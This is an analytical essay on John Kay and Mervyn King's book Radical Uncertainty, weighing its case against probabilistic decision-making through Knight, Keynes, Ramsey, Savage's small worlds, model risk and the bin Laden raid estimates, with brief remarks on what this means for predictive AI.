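# John Kay and Mervyn King's Radical Uncertainty and what it implies for predictive AI

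## Two kinds of uncertainty, and the old dispute behind them

*Radical Uncertainty* is a book about decision-making by two British economists, John Kay and Mervyn King. Kay has held chairs at the London Business School, Oxford and the London School of Economics. King was governor of the Bank of England from 2003 to 2013, including during the 2008 financial crisis. The British edition came out on 5 March 2020 with the subtitle *Decision-making for an unknowable future*, and the American edition followed on 17 March as *Decision-Making Beyond the Numbers*. Kay and King argue that most important decisions cannot be reduced to a calculation with probabilities, and that economists did real damage by teaching that they can. If they are right, there are limits to what we can expect of predictive AI, meaning systems that learn patterns from past data and use them to estimate what is unknown or still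 to come. But Kay and King wrote before modern chatbots existed, and they were arguing with other economists in a dispute that was already about a century old.

Kay and King hold that uncertainty comes from incomplete knowledge, and they divide it into two kinds. Resolvable uncertainty can be removed by looking something up or described with a known probability distribution, which is a list of the possible outcomes with the chance of each. King illustrated both cases in *Embracing Uncertainty*, a lecture he gave at King's College, Cambridge, in late 2025, with the founding date of Trinity College (1546), which a person can look up, and a roll of dice, whose odds a person can work out. Radical uncertainty is the kind that neither method can resolve. King's standard example is Covid-19. People knew that a pandemic was possible, even likely, but nobody could have put a probability on a contagious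 virus emerging from Wuhan in December 2019.

The Wuhan example is weaker than it looks because King chose the city and the month with hindsight, and almost no forecaster could have predicted an event specified that precisely. A fairer question would be whether some new virus would kill a million people within ten years. An epidemiologist with a record of past outbreaks could have given at least a rough probability for that. King also objects that trying to quantify the risk would have got in the way of discussing how to prepare, and this objection applies to the fairer question too. But it concerns whether a number would be useful, which King tends to conflate with whether a sound number exists at all.

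### Where radical uncertainty begins

A roulette player knows every possible outcome and the odds of each. Someone asking about the price of copper in twenty years knows the answer will be a sum of money, but may have no good way of assigning odds to different prices. In some cases a person cannot even list the possible outcomes. Kay remarked in his 2016 essay *Radical uncertainty* that if anyone had described a smartphone to the economist Milton Friedman in 1976, Friedman would not have understood what they were talking about, let alone been able to judge the chances of its invention.

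Roulette is clearly a case of resolvable uncertainty and the smartphone a case of radical uncertainty, but the price of copper is harder to classify. John Maynard Keynes listed it among the things about which no one can calculate a probability, whereas Kay's essay allowed that copper prices and interest rates might be open to probabilistic treatment. Much depends on the data. Insurers can calculate good odds from their long records of motor accidents, as long as the process behind the accidents is stationary (its statistical behaviour stays the same over time). Where no such record exists, or where the process keeps changing, a complete list of outcomes does not help much. King counts Russia's invasion of Ukraine as radical uncertainty, even though Russia would either invade or not, because nobody had grounds for putting odds on the invasion's timing, scale and consequences. The term therefore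 covers every case in which the list of outcomes is incomplete, and many in which the list is complete but the odds have no basis. Kay and King offer no sharp test for when the basis for odds is good enough.

Readers often take the term more narrowly, to mean only things that nobody has thought of. Kirkus Reviews, reviewing *Radical Uncertainty*, likened the idea to the "unknown unknowns" of Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defence secretary. Kay had encouraged this reading in his 2016 essay, which he subtitled "the importance of the things we do not know we do not know". In it he drew on the "black swans" of the writer Nassim Taleb, surprises that no one could have anticipated. By 2020 he and King were using the term much more broadly. In the book they place most of radical uncertainty between two extremes. One is "long tails", unlikely events with calculable odds, such as a fair coin landing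 heads twenty times running (about one chance in a million). The other is true black swans, such as the invention of the wheel, an example Kay gave in an article he wrote during the first months of the pandemic. He insisted in the same article that Covid-19 was not a black swan. He and King had already written in the book that people must expect an epidemic from a virus that did not yet exist. In the 2025 lecture, King described this middle ground with the phrase "we knew something but not enough".

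The wider definition matters a great deal because it includes ordinary matters like a job offer or a business plan, where Kay and King think calculation already runs into difficulty. If only black swans counted as radical uncertainty, a sensible person could calculate nearly all the time and keep something in reserve for shocks.

King spent part of the 2025 lecture on people who publish forecasts while ignoring this problem. That week's British budget had put government borrowing at £138.3 billion for 2025–26, falling each year to £67.2 billion in 2030–31, and King said the chance of the outcomes matching those numbers was close to zero. He is surely right, but the usual remedy is to give a range with probabilities attached, and King distrusts those probabilities too. In the rest of the lecture, he argued that uncertainty is also where new ideas come from. Alexander Fleming found penicillin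 by accident, but he was doing bacteriological research and had the training to see what the mould had done. King also mentioned artificial intelligence as a technology that people could imagine in general terms but whose path they could not predict.

### Knight, Keynes and Ramsey

Two books published in 1921 opened the dispute. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Frank Knight, an American economist later at the University of Chicago, set out to explain why profit exists. Under perfect competition, rivals should bid prices down until they just cover costs. Ordinary risk does not change this. Suppose a shipowner knows that two ships in every hundred sink each year. Nobody can say which two, but an insurer, or the owner of a large enough fleet, can treat the losses as a regular cost and add it to the price. A decision to build something that no one has ever sold has no group of similar cases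 from which to calculate an average. Knight used "risk" for what people can measure and "uncertainty" for what they cannot, and he traced profit to uncertainty alone.

Keynes published *A Treatise on Probability* in the same year. He treated probability as a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion, and he denied that this relation always has a number. His example was a man setting out for a walk when the barometer is high but the clouds are black. Keynes was prepared to argue that rain might then be neither more likely than not, nor less likely, nor equally likely, and that the man might as well decide on a whim whether to take an umbrella. Kay most often quotes a passage from 1937 in which Keynes listed the prospect of a European war, the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years ahead, and concluded, "We simply do not know." (Kay's 2016 essay misdates it to 1921;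 his 2020 article has the right year.) The date matters because Keynes had by then partly conceded to a critic.

The critic was Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician twenty years younger than Keynes, who died at 26. In his essay "Truth and Probability", he proposed that a probability measures how strongly a particular person believes something, and that the odds at which the person will bet reveal it. On this view, a person can put a probability on any subject, however obscure, if they will bet on it. Ramsey's one condition was that these subjective probabilities must be consistent with one another.

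Bets show why the condition matters. Someone who gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.6 will pay 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. If they also give 0.6 to no rain, they will pay 60p for a second ticket that pays £1 if the day stays dry. They have then spent £1.20, but exactly one ticket will pay, so they lose 20p whatever the weather. Someone who gives 0.4 to each outcome will sell both tickets at 40p, collect 80p and owe £1, so they also lose 20p. In general, if the two probabilities are *p* and *q*, an opponent can win the difference between *p* + *q* and 1, so the only way to avoid a certain loss is to make them add up to exactly 1.

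Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and they have used similar sets to defend the other rules of probability. Ramsey mentioned the idea only in passing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Dutch Book Arguments*, and scholars still disagree about what he meant to prove by it. Whatever he meant, the loss of money serves to expose a fault in the bettor's beliefs. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* (2020) describes the bettor as inconsistent because they would accept each bet by itself but refuse the bundle.

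The Dutch book argument doesn't rule out absurd beliefs, as long as they are consistent with one another. Someone who gives rain in the Sahara tomorrow a probability of 0.95 and a dry day 0.05 is safe from a Dutch book, because the two probabilities add up to 1.

### How Ramsey's side won

Keynes wrote after Ramsey's death that he yielded to him up to a point, but how far is disputed. Kay says Keynes accepted Ramsey's argument briefly, then returned to his old position after more experience of policy. Gerrard (2023), in *Ramsey and Keynes Revisited*, thinks that Ramsey influenced Keynes mainly as a philosopher, through a pragmatist account of belief, and that historians have focused too narrowly on the technical points about probability.

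Economists sided with Ramsey. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti had developed the same idea independently, and the American statistician L. J. Savage took it up around 1950. According to Zappia, a historian of economic thought, Savage wanted axioms that would let economists handle uncertainty just as they handled risk. He started from a person's preferences among possible actions rather than from bets with a bookmaker, and laid down rules of consistency for those preferences. One rule, for example, is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. He then proved that a person who obeys all the rules chooses exactly as if they assigned one probability to each possible state of the world and one value to each consequence, then always picked the action with the highest average value. Savage thought the theory suited only what he called small worlds, a restriction his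 followers tended to drop.

Friedman, who had worked with Savage, left Knight's distinction out of his textbook *Price Theory* because, he said, he did not think it valid. He argued that economists could treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event". This is a claim about behavior, so a critic has to show that people do not behave as though they assigned such probabilities, not just that they do not consciously assign them.

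Daniel Ellsberg found such a case in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Given a choice between a prize for drawing red and the same prize for drawing black, most people choose red, as if they thought fewer than 30 balls were black. Given a choice between a prize for "red or yellow" and the same prize for "black or yellow", most choose "black or yellow", as if they thought more than 30 were black. People prefer the odds they know, and no single set of probabilities fits both choices. A follower of Savage can reply that these people should choose differently, but that doesn't defend Friedman's claim, which was about how people actually choose.

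In 1987, Stephen LeRoy and Larry Singell argued that Knight himself shared the modern view and assumed that people act on subjective probabilities. Kay is too quick to treat this as rewriting history. In a later chapter of his book, Knight said that when a single case is at issue, it makes no difference to conduct whether the uncertainty is measurable. The individual turns an opinion into a fraction, so many successes in so many trials, and feels toward it as toward any other probability. Knight even suggested "subjective probability" as another name for uncertainty. He had reservations, and he never gave up his distinction between risk and uncertainty. But on this evidence, he thought people facing real uncertainty do have numbers of a sort, without a group of similar cases to back them up.

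Kay and King, in *Embrace radical uncertainty*, a short piece written before the book, say the idea faded partly because the probabilistic side's world was convenient for economists, who could set it out in axioms and do mathematics with it. Bhidé, in *Uncertainty and Enterprise*, adds that Knight was by all accounts an incomprehensible lecturer and published no other landmark work. In Britain the economist G. L. S. Shackle went on defending Keynes's view from Liverpool, with little support. Kay and King did not share his view at the time, and as young dons in the 1970s they taught their students what Friedman had written. Kay says in *Great Thinkers*, a British Academy podcast about Shackle, that even twenty years earlier the profession would have regarded them as heretics for agreeing with him.

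### Can a sensible person refuse to bet?

In the 2025 lecture, King answers Ramsey that most people do not bet on most things, and are wise not to. He quotes the musical *Guys and Dolls*, in which a father warns his son that a stranger will one day show him a sealed pack of cards and bet that he can make the jack of spades jump out and squirt cider in the son's ear. The father tells him not to take the bet, because he will end up with an ear full of cider. Kay concludes that whoever offers a bet very probably knows more than the person being offered it.

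This is an excellent warning about strangers, but it does not quite work as an objection to subjective probability, because the offer to bet is itself evidence. Before the man speaks, the son thinks it almost impossible that the jack will squirt. Once the man puts money on it, the son should think it quite likely, and a follower of Ramsey can easily describe that change of mind in numbers.

Kay's better reason for refusing is ignorance. He says that he and King neither know nor care which horse will win the Ascot Gold Cup, so no bookmaker will ever make money out of them. This challenges an assumption the betting argument needs, which Christensen spells out in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* (1996), that a person's degree of belief is the price at which they would be equally happy to take either side of the bet. Plenty of people have no such price. Suppose someone will pay at most 30p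 for the rain ticket and at most 30p for the dry one, and will sell either only for 70p or more. Nobody can build a Dutch book against them. If they buy both tickets, they pay at most 60p and collect £1, and if they sell both, they take in at least £1.40 and pay out £1. They are consistent but have no single probability for rain, only a range from 0.3 to 0.7. Keynes had allowed for ranges of this kind in 1921.

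People who refuse to give a probability sometimes still have to act as if they had one. A town below a river has to build a flood barrier or go without one, and putting off the decision means going without for now. Suppose the barrier costs £1 million and would prevent £20 million of damage in a flood. If the council cares only about the money, it acts as if the chance of a flood were above 5% when it builds and below 5% when it doesn't, even if every councillor sincerely says "I don't know". In 1937, just after saying that we simply do not know, Keynes added that the need to act compels practical people to behave as if they had done the calculation.

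This rejoinder is correct, but it establishes less than Ramsey's side wanted. One decision about one barrier shows only whether the council's figure is above or below 5%, and a figure above 5% could be 6% or 60%. To infer an exact figure, an observer would need a long series of choices, most of them imaginary, that all obeyed Savage's rules, and Ellsberg's urn suggests that real people's choices would not. So King can fairly say that nobody is obliged to hold a precise probability for everything, but a council that declines to name one still has to take a view on floods. Having to choose also does not make anybody's figure better founded. One council could put the chance of a flood at 1% and its neighbour at 50%, both could satisfy every axiom, and neither Ramsey nor Savage could tell them which was right without evidence about the river.

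## Small worlds: why a model's odds are not the world's odds

A council that wants better-founded odds on a flood will usually ask someone to build a model. The model's odds apply to the real river only if the model is right, and much of *Radical Uncertainty* is about people who forgot this. Kay and King take their terms for this problem from Savage, whose theory they think later economists misused.

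Savage (1972) explained his method with an omelet in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954. A cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg, possibly rotten, beside it. The cook lists the possible states of the world (the egg is good or rotten) and the possible actions, then works out the consequence of each action in each state. The cook gives each consequence a utility, a number for how much the cook values it. Savage gave no numbers, so the utilities in brackets are illustrative.

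| Action | Egg is good | Egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet (100) | No omelet, five good eggs wasted (0) |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelet, saucer to wash (95) | Five-egg omelet, saucer to wash (80) |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, one good egg wasted (80) | Five-egg omelet (85) |

The cook then gives each state a probability and calculates each action's expected utility, which is the average of its utilities weighted by those probabilities:

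EU(action) = P(good) × U(action, good) + P(rotten) × U(action, rotten)

If the chance of a rotten egg is 10%, the expected utility of using the bowl is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90. For the saucer it is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 80 = 93.5, and for throwing the egg away it is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 85 = 80.5, so the cook should use the saucer. With these utilities, the bowl is best if the chance of a rotten egg is below about 6%, and throwing the egg away is best if it is above 75%.

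This is a small world, because the cook can list everything that matters in advance. The list grows quickly in a more realistic kitchen. If the cook also does not know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelet, the two states become four. If the cook might respond to a spoiled omelet by making toast or going to a restaurant, each plan counts as a separate action. A dozen eggs that might each be good or rotten make 4,096 states, and ten more yes-or-no questions would raise the total to over four million.

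Taken to its logical extreme, Savage's method would require a person to choose a single plan now for the rest of their life, with a provision for every contingency. He called that "utterly ridiculous", and added that it is beyond our power even to plan a picnic or play a game of chess this way. He advised isolating problems small enough for the method and applying it to those. He could give no rules for isolating them, and thought that doing so was a matter of judgment and experience.

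We can't list every possible chess position or everything that might happen at a picnic, but the reasons differ. The rules of chess fix every possible position, so a complete list exists but is far too long to write out. Nobody could complete the list for a picnic, because things might happen that none of the guests had thought of. When Kay and King write about large worlds, they mostly mean situations like the picnic.

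### Did economists ignore the warning?

King (2022), in *Monetary Policy in a World of Radical Uncertainty*, stretches a quotation when he writes that Savage described his own assumptions as "utterly ridiculous". Savage was talking about planning a whole life, and he then defended the method for smaller problems. King has a better case against later economists. He points out that the models central banks now rely on in effect assume complete markets, in which people can trade in advance on every possible contingency. Nobody in such a world needs money as a reserve against the unforeseen, so the models leave money out, even though central banks use them to explain inflation.

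Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, makes the same criticism of modern Bayesians, the followers of Ramsey and Savage, and explains better than King does why the restriction matters. To be consistent in Savage's sense, people have to ask what they would believe after each piece of evidence they might receive, and adjust their opinions until the answers fit together. Savage himself changed his answers to a puzzle by the French economist Maurice Allais when he learned that they were inconsistent. But nobody can make such adjustments for evidence they have never imagined. Binmore argues that after a real surprise a sensible person may rethink the whole question, while a strict Bayesian would only update the old odds. He would keep Savage's theory for games, which are small worlds almost by definition, and for statistical work in which similar starting assumptions have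 worked well before.

Savage also found that a small world can satisfy all his axioms and still give the wrong probabilities, because its "consequences" are usually uncertain prospects themselves. One of his examples was a convertible, which is worth more to an owner who takes it on a long holiday somewhere warm. Suppose someone thinks a dry summer and a wet one equally likely, and values a convertible at 3 in a dry summer and 1 in a wet one. A ticket that wins the car in a dry summer is worth 1.5 to them, and a ticket that wins it in a wet one is worth 0.5. An observer who treats the car as a prize of fixed value will infer that this person puts the chance of a dry summer at 75%, when they put it at 50%. Savage thought people were unlikely to be misled in this way, but he could find no practical test for it and called that "ground for caution".

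### Why the past has to resemble the future

Most economic models take their probabilities from past data. An analyst who calculates tomorrow's odds from the average and spread of ten years of share returns assumes that the process behind the returns is stationary. The same assumption underlies machine-learning systems that predict from past data.

*Reading 'Radical Uncertainty'*, a July 2026 blog post by the statistician datascienceconfidential, uses a toy example to show how wrong estimates can be when the assumption fails. Three outcomes now have chances of 1 in 30, 2 in 30 and 27 in 30, but only the first two happened in the past. An observer who relies on past frequencies assigns those two outcomes chances of one third and two thirds, and assigns zero to the third, which will now happen nine times in ten. More data from the earlier period would only make the observer more confident in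 the wrong estimates.

King gives examples from British monetary policy. In the early 1980s policymakers used the growth of the money supply as a guide, but changes in financial regulation altered the relationship between money and inflation. Later in the decade they used the exchange rate with the Deutschmark, and then German reunification made that a poor guide too. King says central banks' forecasting models do quite well when nothing much is happening and fail when something big happens.

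The science writer Chivers (2020), in *The madness of Mervyn King's uncertainty*, disliked most of the book but found its contrast between economics and physics interesting. Publishing a paper on the orbit of Venus doesn't affect the orbit, but publishing a growth forecast may change how people spend and invest, and so change growth.

Even so, stationarity is less demanding than it sounds. Venus is always moving, and ice-cream sales climb every summer, but the rule behind the change stays the same and a model can learn it. A model runs into trouble when the rule itself changes and the data contain no earlier case of such a change. Kay and King are right that this happens often in economics, but that doesn't mean it happens in every series an economist might forecast, and the only way to find out is to test the forecasts.

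### The 25-standard-deviation days

In August 2007 Goldman Sachs announced that its flagship hedge fund had lost 27% of its value since the start of the year. David Viniar, the bank's chief financial officer, told the *Financial Times* that it had been seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". A standard deviation measures how far results typically stray from their average. Under a normal distribution (the bell curve), the chance of a loss more than *k* standard deviations from the average is, for large *k*, roughly

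e^(−k²/2) ÷ (k√(2π))

Under a normal distribution, the chance of a loss of *k* standard deviations or more shrinks very fast as *k* grows, because *k* is squared in the exponent. Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008), in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, calculated that a loss of two standard deviations or more should occur on about one trading day in 44, one of four about once in 126 years, and one of seven about once in 3 billion years. For 25 standard deviations, the chance on any given day is about 3 in 10^138, comparable to winning a 1-in-2.5-million lottery 21 or 22 times in a row. Commentators at the time had guessed that such a loss would occur once in 100,000 years.

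Kay and King use the remark as an example of someone mistaking a model for the world. *Review of the book John Kay and Mervyn King, Radical Uncertainty*, in the *Journal of Intelligent and Fuzzy Systems*, objects that they misunderstood it. The review argues that a price can move by 25 times its standard deviation, and that such moves are impossible only for normal distributions.

The reviewer is correct about the mathematics. Nassim Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) describes a similar case from 1998, when partners at the failed hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management blamed a "10 sigma" event, meaning one ten standard deviations from the mean. Such an event has a chance of about 1 in 10^23 under a normal distribution. Taleb puts it at 1 in 203 under one fat-tailed distribution, meaning one in which extreme results are much more common. The same distribution gives a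 25-sigma move a chance of about 1 in 1,250, so tails this fat make a large practical difference. Dowd and colleagues had dismissed fat tails on the grounds that moving the decimal point a hundred places would not matter in practice for so small a number.

But Viniar said "several days in a row". Three days at 1 in 1,250 each, if they were independent, would come to about 1 in 2 billion, so a fat-tailed distribution alone would not fix the model. Something had probably changed in the market, or each bad day was helping to cause the next. A Goldman report quoted in The New York Times' *The Quants Explain Disaster* (2007) blamed deleveraging (investors selling holdings to pay down debt) in a market with limited liquidity, rather than news about the companies whose shares the bank held. The reviewer's complaint does not refute the version of the argument that Kay gave to the asset manager Aviva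 Investors. He said Viniar meant, or should have meant, that the events looked impossible on Goldman's model. He added that the data behind the model came from a period in which banks didn't go bust.

*Evaluating probabilities without model risk* (2025) fits a normal curve to 2,013 daily returns of the Dow Jones index and gets a chance of about 1.5 in 10^17 for a one-day loss of more than 10%. Yet the same data include a loss of 13.84%. The paper then estimates an upper limit on the chance of even larger losses without assuming any particular distribution, and finds that a one-day fall of more than 20% should happen at most about once in 12 years. This limit is a helpful alternative to both the normal curve and giving no estimate, though it still assumes that the future market will behave like the past one.

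Goldman sometimes used its models well. According to The New York Times' *Risk Mismanagement* (2009), the bank's risk models and other indicators began to show signs in December 2006 that something was slightly wrong. The models were useful because people treated those signs as a reason to investigate, and in the summer of 2007 Goldman was avoiding the mortgage losses that were hitting its rivals.

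### The chance that the model is wrong

A Bayesian has a standard way to allow for a faulty model. Let E be a day as bad as the ones Viniar described, and let M mean that the model is right. Then

P(E) = P(E given M) × P(M) + P(E given not M) × P(not M)

Suppose there is a 1% chance that M is false, and that if it is, such a day has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. That possibility alone adds 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000, to the probability of such a day, while the possibility that M is true adds only about 3 in 10^138. The total is therefore far higher than M's own figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that M is false.

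*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies this formula to reports on possible catastrophes. If a report's estimate of the chance of disaster is one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is, the overall chance of disaster is just over one in a million. The correction matters only when the original estimate is tiny, and would hardly change an estimate of 10%.

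Kay rejects this sort of calculation. He told Aviva Investors that to get from Goldman's model to the world, you would have to multiply the probability the model gave by the probability that the model was true, which "was clearly very low" and which nobody could have known. He makes two mistakes. His multiplication is only half of the formula, because it leaves out the case in which the model is wrong, which accounts for almost all the risk. And "clearly very low" is itself a rough estimate of the number he says nobody can know, and a rough estimate is enough for a Bayesian to show that 3 in 10^138 is absurd.

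Kay's argument is stronger if the bank wants to do more than reject a silly number. Suppose its staff agree only that the model has between a 0.1% and a 10% chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, a terrible day has a chance of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The overall chance of a terrible day could then be anything from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000. Even the lowest of these is more than 10^130 times the model's figure, so the bank should not have trusted the model. But 1 in 1,000 means about once every four years of trading, and 1 in 10 million means about once every 40,000 years. A bank deciding how much capital to hold needs to know which is closer to the truth, and it cannot learn that from the formula.

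Ord and colleagues admit that accurate values are very unlikely to be available, and that the chance of disaster given a flawed argument is generally harder to judge than the chance of a flaw. "Not M" covers every other way the world might work, including ways nobody has thought of. They judge the chance of a flaw by looking at how often experts have been wrong before. One study they cite estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as papers in the top journals. Figures like these give P(M) some basis in evidence, at least for kinds of work that have a track record.

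King raises a different objection, that anyone who gives probabilities to models will need probabilities for those probabilities, and so on without end. He notes that Savage rejected the idea for this reason. datascienceconfidential replies that statisticians do it all the time, since any Bayesian analysis starts with a probability distribution over probability distributions. The reply works mathematically, because the formula above averages over the two cases and returns one ordinary probability, so nobody has to go further. King's regress is still a fair worry about justification. If someone asks why P(M) is 99%, a record of how often similar models have failed is a better answer than another probability.

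### Equal odds in ignorance

Someone with no such record might call it 50–50, on the principle that possibilities deserve equal odds when there is no reason to favor any of them. Kay and King quote Keynes's argument that this principle leads to a contradiction. Suppose we know nothing about the size or population of any country. By this principle, a man is as likely to live in Great Britain as in France, and as likely to live in Ireland as in France. Since the British Isles consist of Great Britain and Ireland, he is twice as likely to live there as in France. But if we apply the same principle directly to the British Isles and France, he is equally likely to live in either.

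datascienceconfidential sees no contradiction. The person starts with equal odds for each country, learns that the British Isles are Great Britain plus Ireland, and revises the odds as anyone should after learning something new. This deals with a person who really did not know the geography. Keynes's example also works for someone who knew it all along. They can list France, Great Britain and Ireland and give France one third, or list France and the British Isles and give France one half, and their ignorance about population gives them no reason to prefer either list. The same happens with models. If the choice is between M and "not M", equal odds give M 50%. If "not M" is split into nine rival models, M gets 10%.

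So Keynes was right that we cannot derive a probability from ignorance. The argument is weaker against Ramsey and Savage, who required only consistency and never relied on equal odds.

The statistician also objects to Kay and King calling a calculation by the forecaster Nate Silver, about the probability of the September 11 attacks, "meaningless". datascienceconfidential answers that every probability depends on a model, and that a figure correctly worked out within a model makes sense even if the model is worthless. Kay has applied the word more broadly, saying it is meaningless to give a probability of 0.7 to Philadelphia being the capital of Pennsylvania, because it either is the capital or it is not. (The capital is Harrisburg.) By that reasoning, a doctor could never give the chance that a patient already has a disease. The 0.7 has a clear meaning as a report of how confident someone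 is, and Kay would do better to call such numbers unfounded when they are. The two sides are closer on the larger issue than this quarrel suggests, because Kay warns against mistaking a probability that makes sense only within a model for a fact about the world.

### Sam Savage's defence of small models

Savage's son Sam, who also works on decisions under uncertainty, replied to the book in 2020 in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy*. He concedes that it is naive to model a large world in the same way as a small one. He also thinks many big macroeconomic models would break down even in a world with no uncertainty, because small errors in them multiply.

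He argues that small worlds are still relevant. A paper airplane is a better start towards an airliner than a handsome plastic-block replica, because it flies. Accountants need to know more than that 1 + 1 = 2, since they also have to watch for fraud, but nobody could be an accountant without knowing it. He says he was shocked by how many statisticians and economists could not build the simplest model of a game-board spinner.

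The "flaw of averages", the error he is best known for attacking, shows what people can learn from a small model. Suppose a hospital has 100 beds and is equally likely to need 80 or 120. The average need is 100, so a manager who plans with the average expects no shortage, but there is an even chance that 20 patients will have no bed. A manager who understands this will ask better questions about a real hospital, even if no one knows the real odds.

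Sam Savage wants to use such models to build larger ones. His method stores an uncertain quantity as a long list of simulated values that other people can feed into their own models. For example, several competing models of an epidemic could each supply lists of possible infection numbers, and the units of a health-care company could use them to simulate their finances. He doubts that this will ever lead to a model of a large world, but he finds the stories it produces more compelling than stories told without any model.

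His airplane comparison has a weakness, because the same air holds up the paper dart and the airliner, but an economist can't be sure that what is true in the small model will be true in the economy. Linking many small models does not help if they share a mistake, for example because their builders all used data from the same quiet decade. Kay was writing about this kind of simulation when he said that different guesses at the same thing do not add up to a probability distribution. But he allows that simulations may be worth running to illustrate the range of possible outcomes or identify which inputs matter most, and Sam Savage's hospital managers could use them that way.

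## Asking "what is going on here?": narratives, and how reviewers judged them

When people lack good odds for an important decision, Kay and King advise them to start by asking "what is going on here?" and then to work with a story instead of a set of probabilities. Kay admits that the question sounds banal, but Pundit, a New Zealand website, called it perhaps the most useful advice in the book, because people (economists included) tend to jump to a solution before looking at the problem.

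An example shows how the rest of the method works. Suppose a company makes kettles and buys all its thermostats from one factory abroad. Its managers first find out why recent deliveries were late, how much stock they have and who else makes thermostats. They look for the explanation that best fits what they find, which Kay calls abductive reasoning. Then they set out a reference narrative, a realistic story of how they expect things to go. In this story, the factory delivers every month, sales grow slowly, and the company repays its loan in four years. The managers ask other people to find fault with the story. The warehouse manager, for example, may have heard that the factory is losing its engineers. In *What is going on here?*, Cottam describes this sharing of stories as a sort of teamwork.

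The managers can now name the risks, which for Kay are events that threaten the reference narrative, such as the factory closing. They change the plan so that it could survive them. They might keep two months' stock, redesign the kettle to take other thermostats, and pay a second factory a small fee for the right to order at short notice. Engineers call the extra stock redundancy, meaning a wider margin than the minimum. The redesign makes the product more modular, so that one part can fail without the whole failing. The fee buys an option, and Kay told Aviva Investors that the world should do something similar about climate change by investigating fundamental technologies.

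Finance usually measures risk by how much a return varies, which can lead to very different advice. A pension fund that holds mostly bonds has steady returns, but Kay says it offers people the certainty of a low standard of living in retirement. The steady fund is therefore a threat to people who expect a comfortable retirement. He compares this to a man who knows he will hang tomorrow and so has certainty but not security.

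Kay follows the economist Herbert Simon, who held that people "satisfice", meaning they look for a good enough outcome, and he doesn't claim that the resulting plan will be the best one. Someone selling a house, for example, may accept a satisfactory offer without waiting for a better one. According to Mises Wire's *The Problem with "Predictive" Theories of Economics*, Chicago economists replied that this seller is still choosing the best option once we count the cost of waiting. But the seller can't work out whether waiting is worth the cost without knowing the odds of a better offer, and the seller doesn't know those odds.

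A harder problem is deciding how much protection to buy. The kettle company could keep two months' stock or twelve, and no company can afford to protect itself against everything. If it chooses two months, it judges that longer interruptions are too unlikely, or would do too little harm, to justify the expense. That involves a rough judgment of probability, even if nobody writes down a number. Kay and King can reply that a rough judgment is all the company needs, but then they are rejecting false precision rather than probability itself.

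### The raid on bin Laden

Kay and King distinguish puzzles from mysteries. A puzzle has clear rules and "a single solution" (quoted in Frommelt, 2023, *Book Review*), whereas a mystery has "no objectively correct solution". A crossword is a puzzle, while how to govern a country after a war is a mystery, because more information would help but no single fact would settle it.

Their favourite case is President Obama's decision in 2011 to send special forces to a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden might be hiding. After the intelligence failures over Iraq, US analysts had to express their confidence as probabilities. As Kay and King tell it in *The Point Of Probabilities*, an extract from the book, the leader of the CIA team was 95% sure that bin Laden was there. Most of the others said about 80%, and some said only 30% or 40%. Obama told the meeting that it was "50-50".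 He later complained of "probabilities that disguised uncertainty".

Kay and King think the percentages obscured the fact that Obama had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there. The percentages also left out the advisers' reasons. Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director, put the chance at 60%, and he was cautious because he had taken part in the debate over Iraq's supposed weapons. He said the advisers had all seen the same intelligence and differed because of their past experience. A president who hears only "60%" doesn't learn this, and he might well want to ask whether Iraq was a good comparison.

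The fullest reply is Friedman and Zeckhauser's *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2013). They compare conflicting estimates to drawing a marble from one of two urns. If 40% of the marbles in one urn are red and 80% in the other, and you cannot tell which is which, your chance of drawing red is 60%. In the same way, Obama could have averaged estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% to get about 69%. Friedman and Zeckhauser would give less weight to the 40% estimate, because it came from a "red team" assigned to doubt the evidence, and perhaps also to the team leader's 95%.

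They agree with Kay and King that the meeting confused Obama, but they blame the way his advisers presented the numbers. They would have given him one probability and a separate statement of how far new information might move it. Suppose the probability is 70%. In one case, the analysts have tried every way of learning more and expect to end the month somewhere between 60% and 80%. In another, they see a 35% chance of proving that bin Laden is there, a 15% chance of proving that he isn't, and a 50% chance of learning nothing. The average is still 70%, since 0.35 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.7, but the president has a much better reason to wait in the second case. Adding the separate statement is a good answer to the complaint that probabilities disguise uncertainty.

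Friedman and Zeckhauser go too far when they say that a range of probabilities always implies a single figure. With no reason to favor any part of a range from 40% to 80%, they would take the midpoint, 60%. But we could describe the same range as odds between 2:3 and 4:1, and treating all odds in that range as equally likely gives an average probability of 67%. Keynes raised this problem with assigning equal probabilities in ignorance. Here it makes a difference of only seven percentage points, which would rarely change a decision.

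Averaging also fails when people know different things. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both start with a 5% chance that one country will attack another. One learns that the country is secretly importing arms and goes up to 30%, while the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and goes up to 40%. If they shared what they knew, both would go higher still. The starting odds are 1 to 19, and the first clue multiplies them by about 8.1 and the second by about 12.7. If the clues are independent of each other whether or not an attack is coming, the combined odds are about 5.4 to 1, or 84%. The average of the two estimates is only 35%. Kay makes the same point when he says that the wisdom of crowds lies in their combined knowledge, not in the average of what each person knows. This is an excellent reason for advisers to talk to one another, but it hardly counts against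 using probability, which can combine what they know.

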